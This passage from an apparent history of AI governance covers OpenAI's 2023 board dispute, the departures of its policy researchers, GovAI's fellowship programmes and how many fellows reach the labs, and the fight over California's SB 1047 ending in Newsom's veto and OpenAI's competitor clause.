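The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave little detail. More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees then signed a letter calling for his reinstatement, according to The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist's newsletter on AI. Brundage was one of the earliest to sign. Because about nine in ten employees signed, his signature is weak evidence of what he thought of the board's complaints, but it put him on the opposite side from Toner, who had attended his Oxford workshop in 2017. The directors and the policy staff did not act together, even though they knew the same people and shared their concerns about AI.

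The directors faced other pressure. Robison (2023) reports in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that Toner said a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman were phoning employees and saying there had been "an evil coup". Sutskever reversed his position. Altman's terms for returning included the departure of the old board. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora, kept his seat.

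Two of the new directors, the software executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair. OpenAI announced the outcome in March 2024. The lawyers found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that the board had acted within its discretion but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They also found that the decision to remove him had not arisen from concerns about product safety, security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. OpenAI published only a summary of the report, so outsiders cannot see how the lawyers dealt with particular complaints, such as the one about GPT-4.

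The review and Toner both attribute the dismissal to a loss of trust, but they differ on whether that was a good enough reason. Toner has also denied that a technical advance frightened the board. By either account, the two directors with ties to GovAI did not dismiss Altman to impose a policy that GovAI or CSET had proposed.

In May 2024 Toner and McCauley argued in the Economist that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". The joint paper on regulating frontier AI had made much the same argument ten months earlier. Taylor and Summers replied in the magazine that they did not accept the former directors' claims about events at OpenAI.

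The trial did not settle whether Altman had misled his directors, which was only part of the evidence. According to Fortune (2026), Musk's lawsuit alleged that Altman and Brockman had turned OpenAI into a moneymaking venture without his knowledge. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but those claims concerned OpenAI's founding mission.

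### Brundage's reasons for leaving

Brundage stayed for almost a year after the dispute. As senior adviser for AGI readiness, he advised OpenAI's executives and directors on how the company should prepare for more powerful systems. On 23 October 2024 he announced that he would leave that Friday. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he gave several overlapping reasons and said they were hard to rank.

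One reason Brundage gave for leaving was the limit on what he could publish. OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he could not write about everything he thought important. He had helped draft several versions of the publication rules and considered some constraints reasonable in a company, "but for me the constraints have become too much". Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, describes this as OpenAI placing increasingly restrictive limits on his research. Brundage's own wording is more cautious, and is as consistent with the company's growth as with an attempt to silence him.

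He also wanted to be less biased. He thought it was hard to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its staff every day, and he was sure some bias had crept into his analysis. Even without bias, his job affected how others received his work, and he thought people were right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake. He expected this to matter most for claims about how fast AI was improving. He argued that policymakers would need to believe such claims before they acted, but tended to dismiss them as hype when they came from industry.

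Finally, Brundage wanted to work on problems that affect every developer. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world was not ready either. He had already told OpenAI's leaders what he thought the company was missing. The remaining gaps depended on regulation, ways for companies to prove they were being careful, and cooperation between countries, including between the West and China. He thought he could do more about these from outside, through the non-profit work that led to his auditing institute.

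Brundage's essay is friendly to OpenAI. He encouraged people to work there and welcomed some recent additions to its board. The Obsolete Newsletter suggests two reasons for scepticism. OpenAI was then reported to be planning a for-profit restructuring, and Brundage had been uneasy about its first for-profit arm in 2019. He may also have held back criticism for fear of discouraging other safety-minded people from joining. Both points are guesses, though Altman commented on a draft, according to Meyer. Brundage was also in his last week at OpenAI and had just said that working at a company makes impartiality difficult, so he may not have been fully impartial himself.

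### The end of the AGI Readiness team

An OpenAI spokesperson told Meyer that independent policy research would give Brundage the chance to have a wider impact, and that the company was excited to learn from his work. OpenAI also offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models. He had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or make people doubt it.

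OpenAI broke up Brundage's team at the same time. The team's economists had recently moved to Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist. Managers spread the other members among existing teams, and Brundage worked on handing some projects to Josh Achiam, who was setting up a Mission Alignment team. The work may have continued, but OpenAI no longer had a group whose main job was to ask whether the company and the world were prepared.

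Meyer adds background missing from Brundage's essay. Brundage's job, which had once covered safety testing and current AI governance, had narrowed to the prospect of superhuman systems. Meanwhile, OpenAI had hired several people from politics and government. Anna Makanju, a former national security official in the Obama administration, had built up its contacts with governments, and the political operative Chris Lehane had become vice president of global affairs. Chatterji had advised two presidents. Meyer speculates that losing the economists was the final straw.

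That pattern would make sense in a company that faced more legislation every year. A researcher from Oxford could handle much of a lab's policy work when few governments were interested in AI, but the company needed people who knew legislators once bills appeared.

### Four other departures

Four other people who worked on governance or forecasting left OpenAI in 2024. Only one of them, Cullen O'Keefe, had previously been at an Oxford institute.

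O'Keefe's four and a half years at OpenAI ended in early 2024. He does not seem to have given a public reason for leaving.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting, left OpenAI in April 2024 and said he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. He had previously worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group with roots in effective altruism but separate from the four institutes. He is best known for refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. The Obsolete Newsletter reports that, to keep their vested shares, departing employees had to promise never to disparage the company or reveal the agreement. The practice went back to at least 2019. Altman said in May 2024 that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that the clause embarrassed him.

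The exit agreements make it harder to interpret the silence of people who left earlier. Someone who gave no reason before May 2024 may have had no complaint, or may have stood to lose a large sum of money by making one.

Richard Ngo, who worked on forecasting and governance, resigned from OpenAI in November 2024. He told colleagues that he still had many unanswered questions about the previous twelve months, which made it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world in the long run. He had previously been an engineer on DeepMind's safety team and a doctoral student at Cambridge, so OpenAI had not recruited him from a governance institute's staff.

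Rosie Campbell left at the end of the same month. She had joined in 2021 to work on safety rules for OpenAI's online service and later moved to Brundage's policy research team. She had previously worked at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by technology companies. In her farewell message she wrote that, with Brundage gone and the team dissolved, she could not see a place for her kind of work, and that some of the past year's changes had unsettled her. She later testified that OpenAI had let the team's members look for other jobs in the company, but that she had not found one she wanted. She also said that the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley lacked "the same kind of safety experience". Brundage's more positive remark about the board may refer to directors who joined later.

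### Who remained at the end of 2024

Three of the people described so far held a post, fellowship or internship in governance research at FHI or GovAI before joining OpenAI's staff, and all three had left the company by the end of 2024. Others had looser or more technical connections to the two institutes.

| Person | Connection to the institutes | Left OpenAI | Reason given in public |
|---|---|---|---|
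| Jade Leung | Head of research and partnerships at GovAI | By 2024, for the British government | None known |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Intern and later affiliate of GovAI | Early 2024 | None known |
| Miles Brundage | Research fellow at FHI | October 2024 | Publishing limits, impartiality, work across the industry |
| Jan Leike | Technical researcher affiliated with FHI | May 2024, for Anthropic | Safety had come second to products |
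| Girish Sastry | Co-wrote a paper with an FHI researcher | By April 2025 | None known |

Sastry is the one uncertain case, because it is unclear whether he was still at OpenAI in December 2024. He had left by April 2025, when he, Campbell, Kokotajlo, Ngo and eight other former employees backed a legal brief in Musk's case. Most of the twelve had worked on safety or policy (Fortune, 2025). Amanda Askell and Michael Page, who came from the Centre for Effective Altruism, had left years before. The count also omits anyone whose name is not public. GovAI reported in 2024 that former fellows had taken full-time jobs at OpenAI, but did not say who they were or whether they had stayed.

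Leung, O'Keefe and Brundage all left OpenAI, but this gives no reason to think that people from the institutes left at an unusual rate. The Obsolete Newsletter checked four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of the 29 authors then at OpenAI remained. If each of the three had the same 83% chance of leaving, the chance of all three leaving would be about 57%. The comparison is rough, because the 29 include some of the same people and Leung joined later.

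The departures are still a problem for Dafoe's argument, because his advisers have to be present when an important decision arrives. If the most important decisions about AGI are still to come, an adviser who leaves after two to six years may miss them. By late 2024, when OpenAI was considering a new corporate structure and building more capable models, all three had left.

A supporter of placement could answer that leaving is part of the plan. Leung took her knowledge of a lab to a government body that tests the labs' models, and Brundage's work on red teaming and system cards did not depend on his staying. This is a fair reply, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any career counts as a success if researchers have influence by staying at a lab and spread expertise by leaving. A stricter test would be to identify which decisions went differently because of the researcher,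 but only people inside OpenAI know much about that. Brundage gave some of his advice privately to executives and directors, and neither he nor they have published it.

The board dispute is a stronger test of placement than any of the staff jobs, because Toner and McCauley did not need to persuade the chief executive, Sam Altman. They had the legal power to remove him and used it, but he returned in less than five days. The two directors had the kind of access that Dafoe wanted for advisers, but most employees trusted Altman more, and OpenAI could not operate without them. The board's decision might have held if it had explained itself better, so the episode does not prove that outside directors are bound to fail.

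OpenAI's experience also does not carry over easily to the other labs. Google DeepMind had no comparable dispute over its leadership, and Dafoe and Barnhart were both still in their posts there in 2025. So few people are involved at each company that a single resignation can change the comparison.

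## 2024–2026: Larger fellowships, and how many fellows reach the labs

Most people who had moved from an institute to a lab by 2024 were researchers or managers whose names are public. By then GovAI was training more people each year than it employed. It took 12 seasonal fellows in 2022, 24 in 2023, 36 in 2024 and, by its main count, 81 in 2025, more than in the previous three years combined. Fellowships last three months, after which the fellows need another job. If even a small share of them went to the labs, they could soon outnumber the staff who moved earlier. GovAI publishes a good deal about the programme, but not the share of fellows who join the labs.

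### How the fellowships work

Emma Bluemke managed GovAI's research for about two years. When she took on the fellowship, a cohort had four people and, as GovAI puts it, "very little structure". She added question-and-answer sessions, careers advice and practical policy work. GovAI moved from Oxford to London in April 2025. Fellows on the research track now spend three months there and earn £12,000, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. GovAI pairs each fellow with a supervisor from its staff or wider network. Fellows spend two weeks exploring the field before choosing a project, which might become a report, journal article, newspaper opinion piece or blog post.

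Fellows also attend weekly seminars, question experts, present unfinished work to each other and go to social events. GovAI encourages them to discuss their next job with its staff and contacts. When GovAI surveyed alumni in 2024, they said the people they had met through it had helped their careers a lot. Some of those contacts work for a lab. In late 2026 GovAI still listed four Google DeepMind employees among its affiliates, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic.

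GovAI's staff choose the fellows. Candidates send a written application, and those who get through take an automated test of abstract reasoning lasting about 20 minutes. GovAI then pays the remaining candidates to complete a work test from home, interviews the best of them and checks their references. It doesn't require a degree. It looks for clear writing and reasoning, relevant expertise, good judgement about which research is worth doing, and "a serious interest in using your career to contribute to AI governance". The fellows therefore already intend to work in the field, and some would have done so without a fellowship.

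The programme has two newer branches. In October 2025 GovAI started a fellowship in Washington for people who want to work on American AI policy, with bipartisan engagement as a stated aim. In 2026 it added an "Applied Track" in London for people with experience in communications, advocacy, events, fundraising or management. Applied fellows work on practical projects that GovAI or a partner organisation proposes. GovAI's list of past partners includes the British government's AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until 2025), Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving, but no AI company.

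### Scholars, secondments and the part-time course

The research scholar post lasts a year and offers more freedom. Scholars can do policy, social science or technical research, advise officials or start their own project. GovAI supported 14 of them in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Some have helped inform the labs' safety frameworks, and one used the year to start an organisation that builds safety tests and training environments for the labs. Someone who sells services to a lab may know its staff well without ever being employed there.

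GovAI also lends scholars and other staff to public bodies, part-time or full-time. In 2024 and 2025 they went to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the AI Security Institute and the OECD. GovAI says these secondments are for scholars who want direct experience of policy. None of the secondments it describes was to a lab.

The part-time policy course began as an eight-week pilot in early 2023 and grew to 12 weeks. Sixteen people finished it in 2025. The 2026 version is free and is for professionals in the American government and think tanks, who do three hours of reading and two hours of evening sessions a week. Because participants keep their jobs, the course mainly teaches officials about AI and is unlikely to supply many recruits to the labs.

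Fellows can move from one of these programmes to another. Lennart Heim came to GovAI as a winter fellow with little experience, became a research scholar and then joined the research staff. Within two years he was a leading specialist in compute governance, and GovAI calls him an advertisement for its training. He left in early 2024 to run a team at RAND, a think tank rather than an AI lab.

### Applications, places and spending

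Applications have grown much faster than places. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) reports that applications grew more than 14-fold from 2023 to 2024, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that they nearly doubled again. The acceptance rates below are the number of fellows divided by the number of applications.

| Year | Applications | Seasonal fellows | Acceptance rate | GovAI's total spending |
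|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 670 | 24 | 3.6% | $3.9m |
| 2024 | 9,700 | 36 | 0.37% | $6.07m |
| 2025 | 18,000 | 81 | 0.45% | $11.9m |

GovAI accepted about one applicant in 28 in 2023 and one in 222 in 2025. The 2025 rate is based on 81 fellows, which fits GovAI's statement that the number of fellows rose by 125%. Garfinkel's introduction to the annual report gives 74 fellows, which would make the rate one in 243. GovAI does not explain the difference.

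All these rates are approximate. People apply for January places the summer before, so some of a year's applicants are competing for the next year's places, and a person who applies twice may be counted twice. Part of the rise in applications came from GovAI running three cohorts in 2025 instead of two. Applications per cohort rose about 24%, from 4,850 to 6,000. A 14-fold jump in one year suggests that many people applied without much preparation, so a serious candidate's chances are probably much better than one in 222, though still poor.

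The 2025 spending paid for much more than training. About 60% went on staff, including the fellows' pay, about 20% on premises and equipment, and the rest on contractors, events and travel. That year GovAI also increased its research team from 11 to 17 people and fitted out the London office. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* offered £12,000. At that rate, pay for 81 fellows would have come to just under £1m, roughly a tenth of the budget. Dividing the budget by 81 gives an upper limit of about $147,000 per fellow. The cost of getting one person into a lab is impossible to estimate, because neither the cost of the training nor the number of fellows who reach the labs is public.

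### The 60% figure

GovAI reports that about 60% of alumni have a longer-term AI governance job a year after their fellowship ends. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary jobs or other fields. GovAI counts AI safety outside governance as another field, so a fellow who joined a lab's technical safety team would be among the remaining 40%.

The figure cannot cover most of the record 2025 intake, because they had finished their fellowships less than a year before GovAI published it. If it covers the 72 people who were fellows from 2022 to 2024, about 43 of them had such jobs, which could be at a ministry, think tank, university or lab. GovAI names some of the employers, and the list changes from year to year.

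| Fellows | Government | Think tanks and other non-profits | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to early 2024 | UK AI Safety Institute | AI Now Institute, RAND | Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| 2024 | UK technology department, EU AI Office, US Department of Commerce | RAND, Future of Life Institute, French Center for AI Safety | Google DeepMind, Frontier Model Forum |
| 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Foundation for American Innovation, Institute for Law & AI, Safe AI Forum | Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Frontier Model Forum |

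GovAI gives these employers as examples, so OpenAI may have kept hiring fellows even though it appears only in the first row. Each listing means the employer took at least one fellow. If GovAI was describing different people each year, at least three fellows went to Google DeepMind, one to OpenAI and one to Anthropic. Those five are about 3% of the 153 fellows from 2022 to 2025, but the true share could be ten times as high and still fit everything GovAI has published.

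Even a small share of fellows going to the labs would matter. If 5% of the 2025 fellows did, that would be four people from a single year. GovAI planned to take about 100 fellows in 2026, and the same share would be about five people.

GovAI probably has most of the data an outsider would need to calculate the share of fellows who go on to work for the labs. In 2025 it built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers, which it plans to use for outreach, selection and career support. It would have to publish, for each cohort, how many fellows it had traced and how many worked for each lab after a fixed period. A count after one year would miss someone who might spend three years in government first, so a count after five years would help too. The numbers should separate public policy, policy research, frontier-risk and technical jobs, and should show who already worked for a lab before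 the fellowship. GovAI could release these totals without naming anyone.

Such a count would still not show that fellows reached the labs because of the fellowship. Respondents to the 2024 survey estimated, on average, that it had sped up their careers by a year and increased their future impact by 50%, but GovAI gives no response rate, and nobody can observe the careers they would have had without it. GovAI knows which candidates reached the final interview and narrowly missed a place, so comparing fellows with them would be a better test. If a similar share of those candidates ended up at the labs, the fellowship would deserve little credit for the fellows' jobs there.

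ERA, a similar programme in Cambridge that has supported more than 200 fellows, offers a rough comparison. Its *Alumni outcomes* features 27 alumni who work on risks from frontier AI. Four are at GovAI, three at the UK AI Security Institute and none at the three labs. ERA chose the names and may have preferred to highlight public-interest employers, so the list cannot prove that few ERA fellows go to labs. It can also be hard to credit a hire to one programme. One alumna went from ERA to a GovAI scholarship and then to Microsoft, so either programme could count her.

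### The moves with names attached

People who moved from GovAI's staff or FHI are easier to track. The table includes those who held a governance research post, an internship or a management job at either institute and then joined a lab. It leaves out technical safety researchers, such as Leike, and people whose only link is a co-written paper.

| Lab | Person | Post at the institute | Work at the lab | Joined |
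|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Miles Brundage | Research fellow, FHI | Policy research, later head of it | 2018 |
| OpenAI | Cullen O'Keefe | Summer intern, Dafoe's Oxford centre | Policy research and legal work | 2019 |
| OpenAI | Jade Leung | Head of research and partnerships, GovAI | Governance adviser, later governance lead | 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Allan Dafoe | Founder and director, GovAI | Head of strategy and governance, later also frontier safety | 2021 |
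| Google DeepMind | Joslyn Barnhart | Applied research lead, GovAI | Research scientist | By May 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Toby Shevlane | Research fellow, GovAI | Research scientist, including work on dangerous-capability tests | By May 2023 |
| Anthropic | Anne le Roux | Head of partnerships, GovAI | Chief of staff to the president | 2023 |
| Anthropic | Emma Bluemke | Research manager, GovAI | Building new programmes | 2024 |

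Eight people in about six years is a small number, and Brundage, O'Keefe, Leung and Shevlane have since left the labs. The table lists no named move after 2024, although GovAI's fellowships more than doubled in size in 2025. Senior staff may have stopped leaving for the labs, or the newer recruits may be junior people whom GovAI identifies only by employer.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind hired people to do research on governance, while Anthropic hired two people who had run parts of GovAI. Le Roux headed programme operations and then partnerships. Bluemke had also done research, including co-writing GovAI's 2023 expert survey, but GovAI praised her mainly for expanding and organising the fellowships. Anthropic seems to have valued their experience of building a young organisation. Bluemke joined after Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy, so she is no more likely than le Roux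 to have been a source of it.

GovAI also reported that at least one of its 2025 fellows went to Anthropic, but did not say what job they took. That person might well work on policy, so the pattern could already be out of date.

### Moves through government

Researchers also move between government and the labs, in both directions. The best-documented move is Leung's, from OpenAI to the British government. By November 2025 she was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, and she still held both posts in late 2026. As the prime minister's adviser, she can influence decisions that affect every lab, including rules that no single company would adopt alone.

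Other GovAI people have gone straight to the same institute. GovAI reported in 2025 that former fellows and scholars were working there. Its staff had already worked there on secondment and co-written research with the institute on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The institute, a British body that tests the labs' models, therefore draws on the same small field as the labs.

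Several of these people took part in an event that GovAI held in London on 10 November 2025, two years after the first AI summit. Leung gave a talk, as did the junior minister responsible for AI and a research scientist from Google DeepMind. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who worked on international policy at Anthropic, sat on the panel with a former adviser to the prime minister.

Rajkumar had already co-written a 2024 paper with GovAI researchers on how to keep track of AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals with little supervision. It covered identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and activity logs. In January 2025 they published another on "agent infrastructure", meaning shared systems outside the agents. These could link an agent's actions to a responsible person, shape how agents deal with one another, and detect and repair the harm they do. The two papers show that Rajkumar, like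 Sastry at OpenAI, collaborated with GovAI, but not that GovAI trained him or placed him at Anthropic.

Fellows who reach a lab through a government job are the hardest to count. If a fellow joined the AI Security Institute in 2025 and a lab hired her in 2028, GovAI's one-year measure would record a placement in government, and her profile at the lab might mention only her last job. Overcounting is also possible. GovAI advertises that its alumni, affiliates and staff have experience in the US National Security Council, the White House science office, the Senate and the Commerce and Homeland Security departments, but some of them may have had those jobs before they had any connection with GovAI.

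Government routes probably matter even more for CSET, which hired from the security services and named government bodies as destinations for its staff. Any CSET analysts who reach a lab's policy team are therefore likely to look like former officials, and a search for direct moves from institutes to labs would miss them.

### Who runs policy at the labs

Six of the eight people in the table did policy research or frontier-risk work, two had management jobs and none led a public policy team. The split between research and public policy is clearest at OpenAI, where Brundage and Leung, who led policy research and governance work, came from FHI and GovAI, while Makanju and Lehane, who handled relations with governments, came from government and politics.

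The heads of frontier-risk teams are less clear examples of governance institutes supplying staff. Dafoe joined Google DeepMind to lead long-term strategy and took on frontier-risk work later. Madry, whose team wrote OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, came from MIT. A frontier-risk team needs people who can build and run difficult technical tests, and the governance institutes employ few of them.

Of these six leaders, three of the four in policy research or frontier risk came from an institute, and neither of the two in public policy did. This fits the idea that the institutes mainly supplied researchers, but six people are too few to establish it. If the three former institute staff had been assigned to the six jobs at random, there would be a one in five chance that neither public policy job went to any of them. The sample is also biased, because people with links to the institutes are more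 likely to appear in a history of the institutes. A fair test would require listing everyone who has led each type of team at all three labs and looking up their previous employers.

The kind of work fellows do is better evidence than the count. GovAI's fellows spend three months on the kind of study that a policy research team produces, and a fellowship in London teaches little about lobbying. Rajkumar's international policy post at Anthropic comes closest to an exception, since it may well involve dealing with governments, but his documented link to GovAI is through research.

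GovAI lists policy engagement professionals, communications staff and programme managers among the people the field most needs, and it created the Applied Track in response. The Washington fellowship focuses on how the American political system makes AI policy, which is closer to the work of a lab's public policy team. Former fellows might therefore start to join those teams as well. The first Applied Track cohort was part of the summer 2026 fellowship, which ended on 28 August, so GovAI's one-year measure will not cover them until late 2027.

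## 2024–2026: Where the labs' positions and the researchers' proposals parted

By May 2024 all three labs had published a frontier safety framework, but each lab still judged its own test results and could rewrite its own rules. California then tried to make such frameworks a legal requirement, and the European Union wrote its own code. The labs disagreed about the California bill. Later, OpenAI and Anthropic each made some of their safety promises depend on what competitors did.

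### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100m to train and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure that Anderljung and colleagues had used as an example. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, developers would have to set up safety procedures before training such a model, then assess its risks and have third-party auditors check the work before using or releasing the model. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would oversee this. The bill also protected whistleblowers and required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check who their customers were. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

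Much of the bill resembled the joint paper on regulating frontier AI, which had proposed safety standards, whistleblower protection and enforcement. The bill left out licences. It went further on audits than Brundage and colleagues had in 2020, when they asked only for a task force to study the options.

In May, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) examined the main alternative to regulation, letting injured people sue, in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale, and the other two worked with GovAI. American tort law already requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure others. A lab that released a model without decent safeguards might therefore have to pay if a criminal used it to write a destructive computer worm, unless the court thought that nobody could have foreseen the crime. The three saw advantages in relying on courts, which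 judge each case after the event, so nobody has to write rules ahead of the technology. They also thought an industry would find it harder to influence many courts than one agency.

Van der Merwe and colleagues also thought that lawsuits would work badly for the largest risks. A victim has to show that a particular model caused the harm. A company cannot pay out more than it has, so a lab worth $50bn has the same financial reason to prevent a $50bn disaster as a $1tn one. The labs most confident in their models would release the most, whether or not that confidence was justified. A lab might avoid looking for dangers, because its records could help a plaintiff. If forced to choose, they would probably have chosen regulation, with liability as a supplement. They did not mention SB 1047, but the debate over the bill soon centred on the same choice between regulation and liability.

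Some governance researchers thought the bill was too weak. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, called it an important first step that fell short. He wanted even careful developers to pay for the harm their frontier models caused. The Institute for Law & AI, where O'Keefe directs research, republished his article.

### Anthropic's amendments

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it would support the bill only with substantial changes. Anthropic agreed that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, and that every frontier developer should publish a safety plan. It objected to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue a company over an inadequate plan before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy, but the first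 product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic argued that a new agency with no experience of building frontier models might choose the wrong rules and then lock the industry into them.

Anthropic instead proposed deterrence. A company would have to publish a plan and be honest about following it, but would decide what the plan contained. If a catastrophe followed, meaning mass casualties or more than $500m in damage, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care.

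Anthropic's proposal relied on lawsuits for the disasters where van der Merwe and colleagues thought lawsuits were weakest. It better addressed their worry that labs would avoid looking for dangers, because a lab would at least have to publish a plan and not lie about it. Van der Merwe and colleagues had also suggested that legislatures define what reasonable care requires of a lab, while Anthropic wanted companies to work that out as they went.

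Anthropic got roughly half of what it asked for. The table draws on Anthropic's two letters and on the think tank Carnegie Endowment's account of the amended bill (2024).

| Issue | Bill in July 2024 | Anthropic's request | Amended bill in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement before any harm | Large penalties for an inadequate plan | Only for a missing or ignored plan, false statements or an imminent catastrophe | Much narrower, but the attorney general could still seek a court order |
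| Oversight | Frontier Model Division | No new agency | Nine-member board, with more duties for an existing agency |
| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Still too fast, in Anthropic's view |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Required | Removed | Kept |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees only, for reports about the safety plan | Still too broad, in Anthropic's view |

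Not everyone working on AI safety welcomed the July letter. The Nation (2024) quoted a researcher at a leading company who said their safety colleagues seemed "annoyed with the Anthropic letter" and broadly in favour of the bill. It also cited Vox's report that safety groups had expected Anthropic to welcome oversight, and noted that Anthropic had taken $6bn from Google and Amazon. Wiener told the magazine that he liked most of the proposals but was reluctant to give up enforcement before harm occurred.

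In a letter signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. One of Amodei's remaining worries was that the state might use auditors to control what went into the plans. Companies would have to commission audits, and although they could ignore the recommendations, a state agency could set binding requirements for the auditors. Amodei did not object to auditing itself, and listed third-party auditors among the ways to make regulation adaptable.

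He also thought detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once the industry had settled on good practice. By that estimate, they could make sense between August 2026 and August 2027.

### Opposition from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener its own letter on the same day. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, opposed the bill, arguing that Congress and federal agencies should regulate frontier models. The bill would have had state officials enforce plans against chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Kwon said that the federal government had the expertise for this, and that states competing for the same few specialists would spread them too thinly. He also warned that engineers and companies would leave California. He suggested that states could concentrate on issues such as deepfakes, bias in hiring and building data centres.

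Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was right about the duties on developers, since Kwon objected to California enforcing them but did not complain about the tests or the safety plans.

OpenAI could claim consistency, since the licensing agency Altman requested in 2023 would have been federal. Anthropic also accepted that national security might in theory belong with the federal government, but doubted that Congress would act in time. The two labs therefore differed less here about principle than about what Congress would do.

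Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", The Markup reported. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the bill's opponents, who included OpenAI and Meta, wanted California to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the development of models. The 2023 joint paper, which two Google DeepMind employees co-wrote, had argued that regulating only uses would leave gaps. Google had opposed a new AI agency that year, so its position on the bill was no surprise, and the presence of Dafoe's team had not changed it.

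### Lab employees who supported the bill

Two former OpenAI employees answered Kwon two days later in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024). They wrote that the federal bills OpenAI preferred would neither protect whistleblowers nor stop a company from releasing a dangerous product, and that Congress could override the state law if it ever did act. They pointed out that the labs had already promised most of what the bill required, to the White House and at an AI summit in Seoul, and that OpenAI had stayed in Europe after warning that it might leave over the EU's AI Act. They wrote of Altman that "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it".

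Daniel Kokotajlo, a former member of OpenAI's policy staff, told CalMatters, in an article that The Markup published, that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India an OpenAI model without the approval that OpenAI's safety rules required. He believed that SB 1047 would have prevented this or prompted an employee to report it. Kokotajlo had resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI, so he was hardly neutral. Still, an outside researcher could not have raised the incident, and it was a better argument for enforcement than anything in the joint papers, which contained only predictions that companies might cut corners.

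Kokotajlo also had some effect on the bill. In June he and more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google called for stronger protection for AI whistleblowers. An Assembly committee soon recommended expanding the bill's protections. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said she had helped add them because insiders felt muzzled by the agreements they had signed. Anthropic then asked the legislature to narrow those protections.

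On 9 September about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The signatories wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 signatures and, citing the San Francisco Standard, reported that 19 came from Google DeepMind, 15 from OpenAI and three from Meta, all companies that opposed the bill. Jan Leike, the former FHI affiliate who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, also signed, as did Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah. The 34 signatories at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were a small part of the two workforces, but they show that a lab's public position may not reflect what its safety-minded staff think.

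### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and he thought a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. But he objected to selecting models by the cost and computing power of their training. He said smaller specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting.

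The joint paper's case for regulating development as well as use answers the last point. The point about size is harder to answer, because a small model with a dangerous specialised ability would fall outside any rule based on computing power. Anderljung and colleagues had themselves suggested exempting models below a threshold.

### Competitor clauses

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly announce any adjustment. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

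The reasoning behind such a clause starts from marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. If criminals can already get help with cyberattacks from a competitor's unprotected model, a lab that blocks the same requests does little to stop them, while its honest customers put up with the restrictions. The argument works only if the competitor's model is about as capable and as easy to obtain, and if it stays unprotected. If the competitor repaired its safeguards a month later, the lab that had copied it would become the weak point.

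Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause as soon as it appeared. It also reported the complaint that OpenAI had made its tests for the spread of disinformation voluntary.

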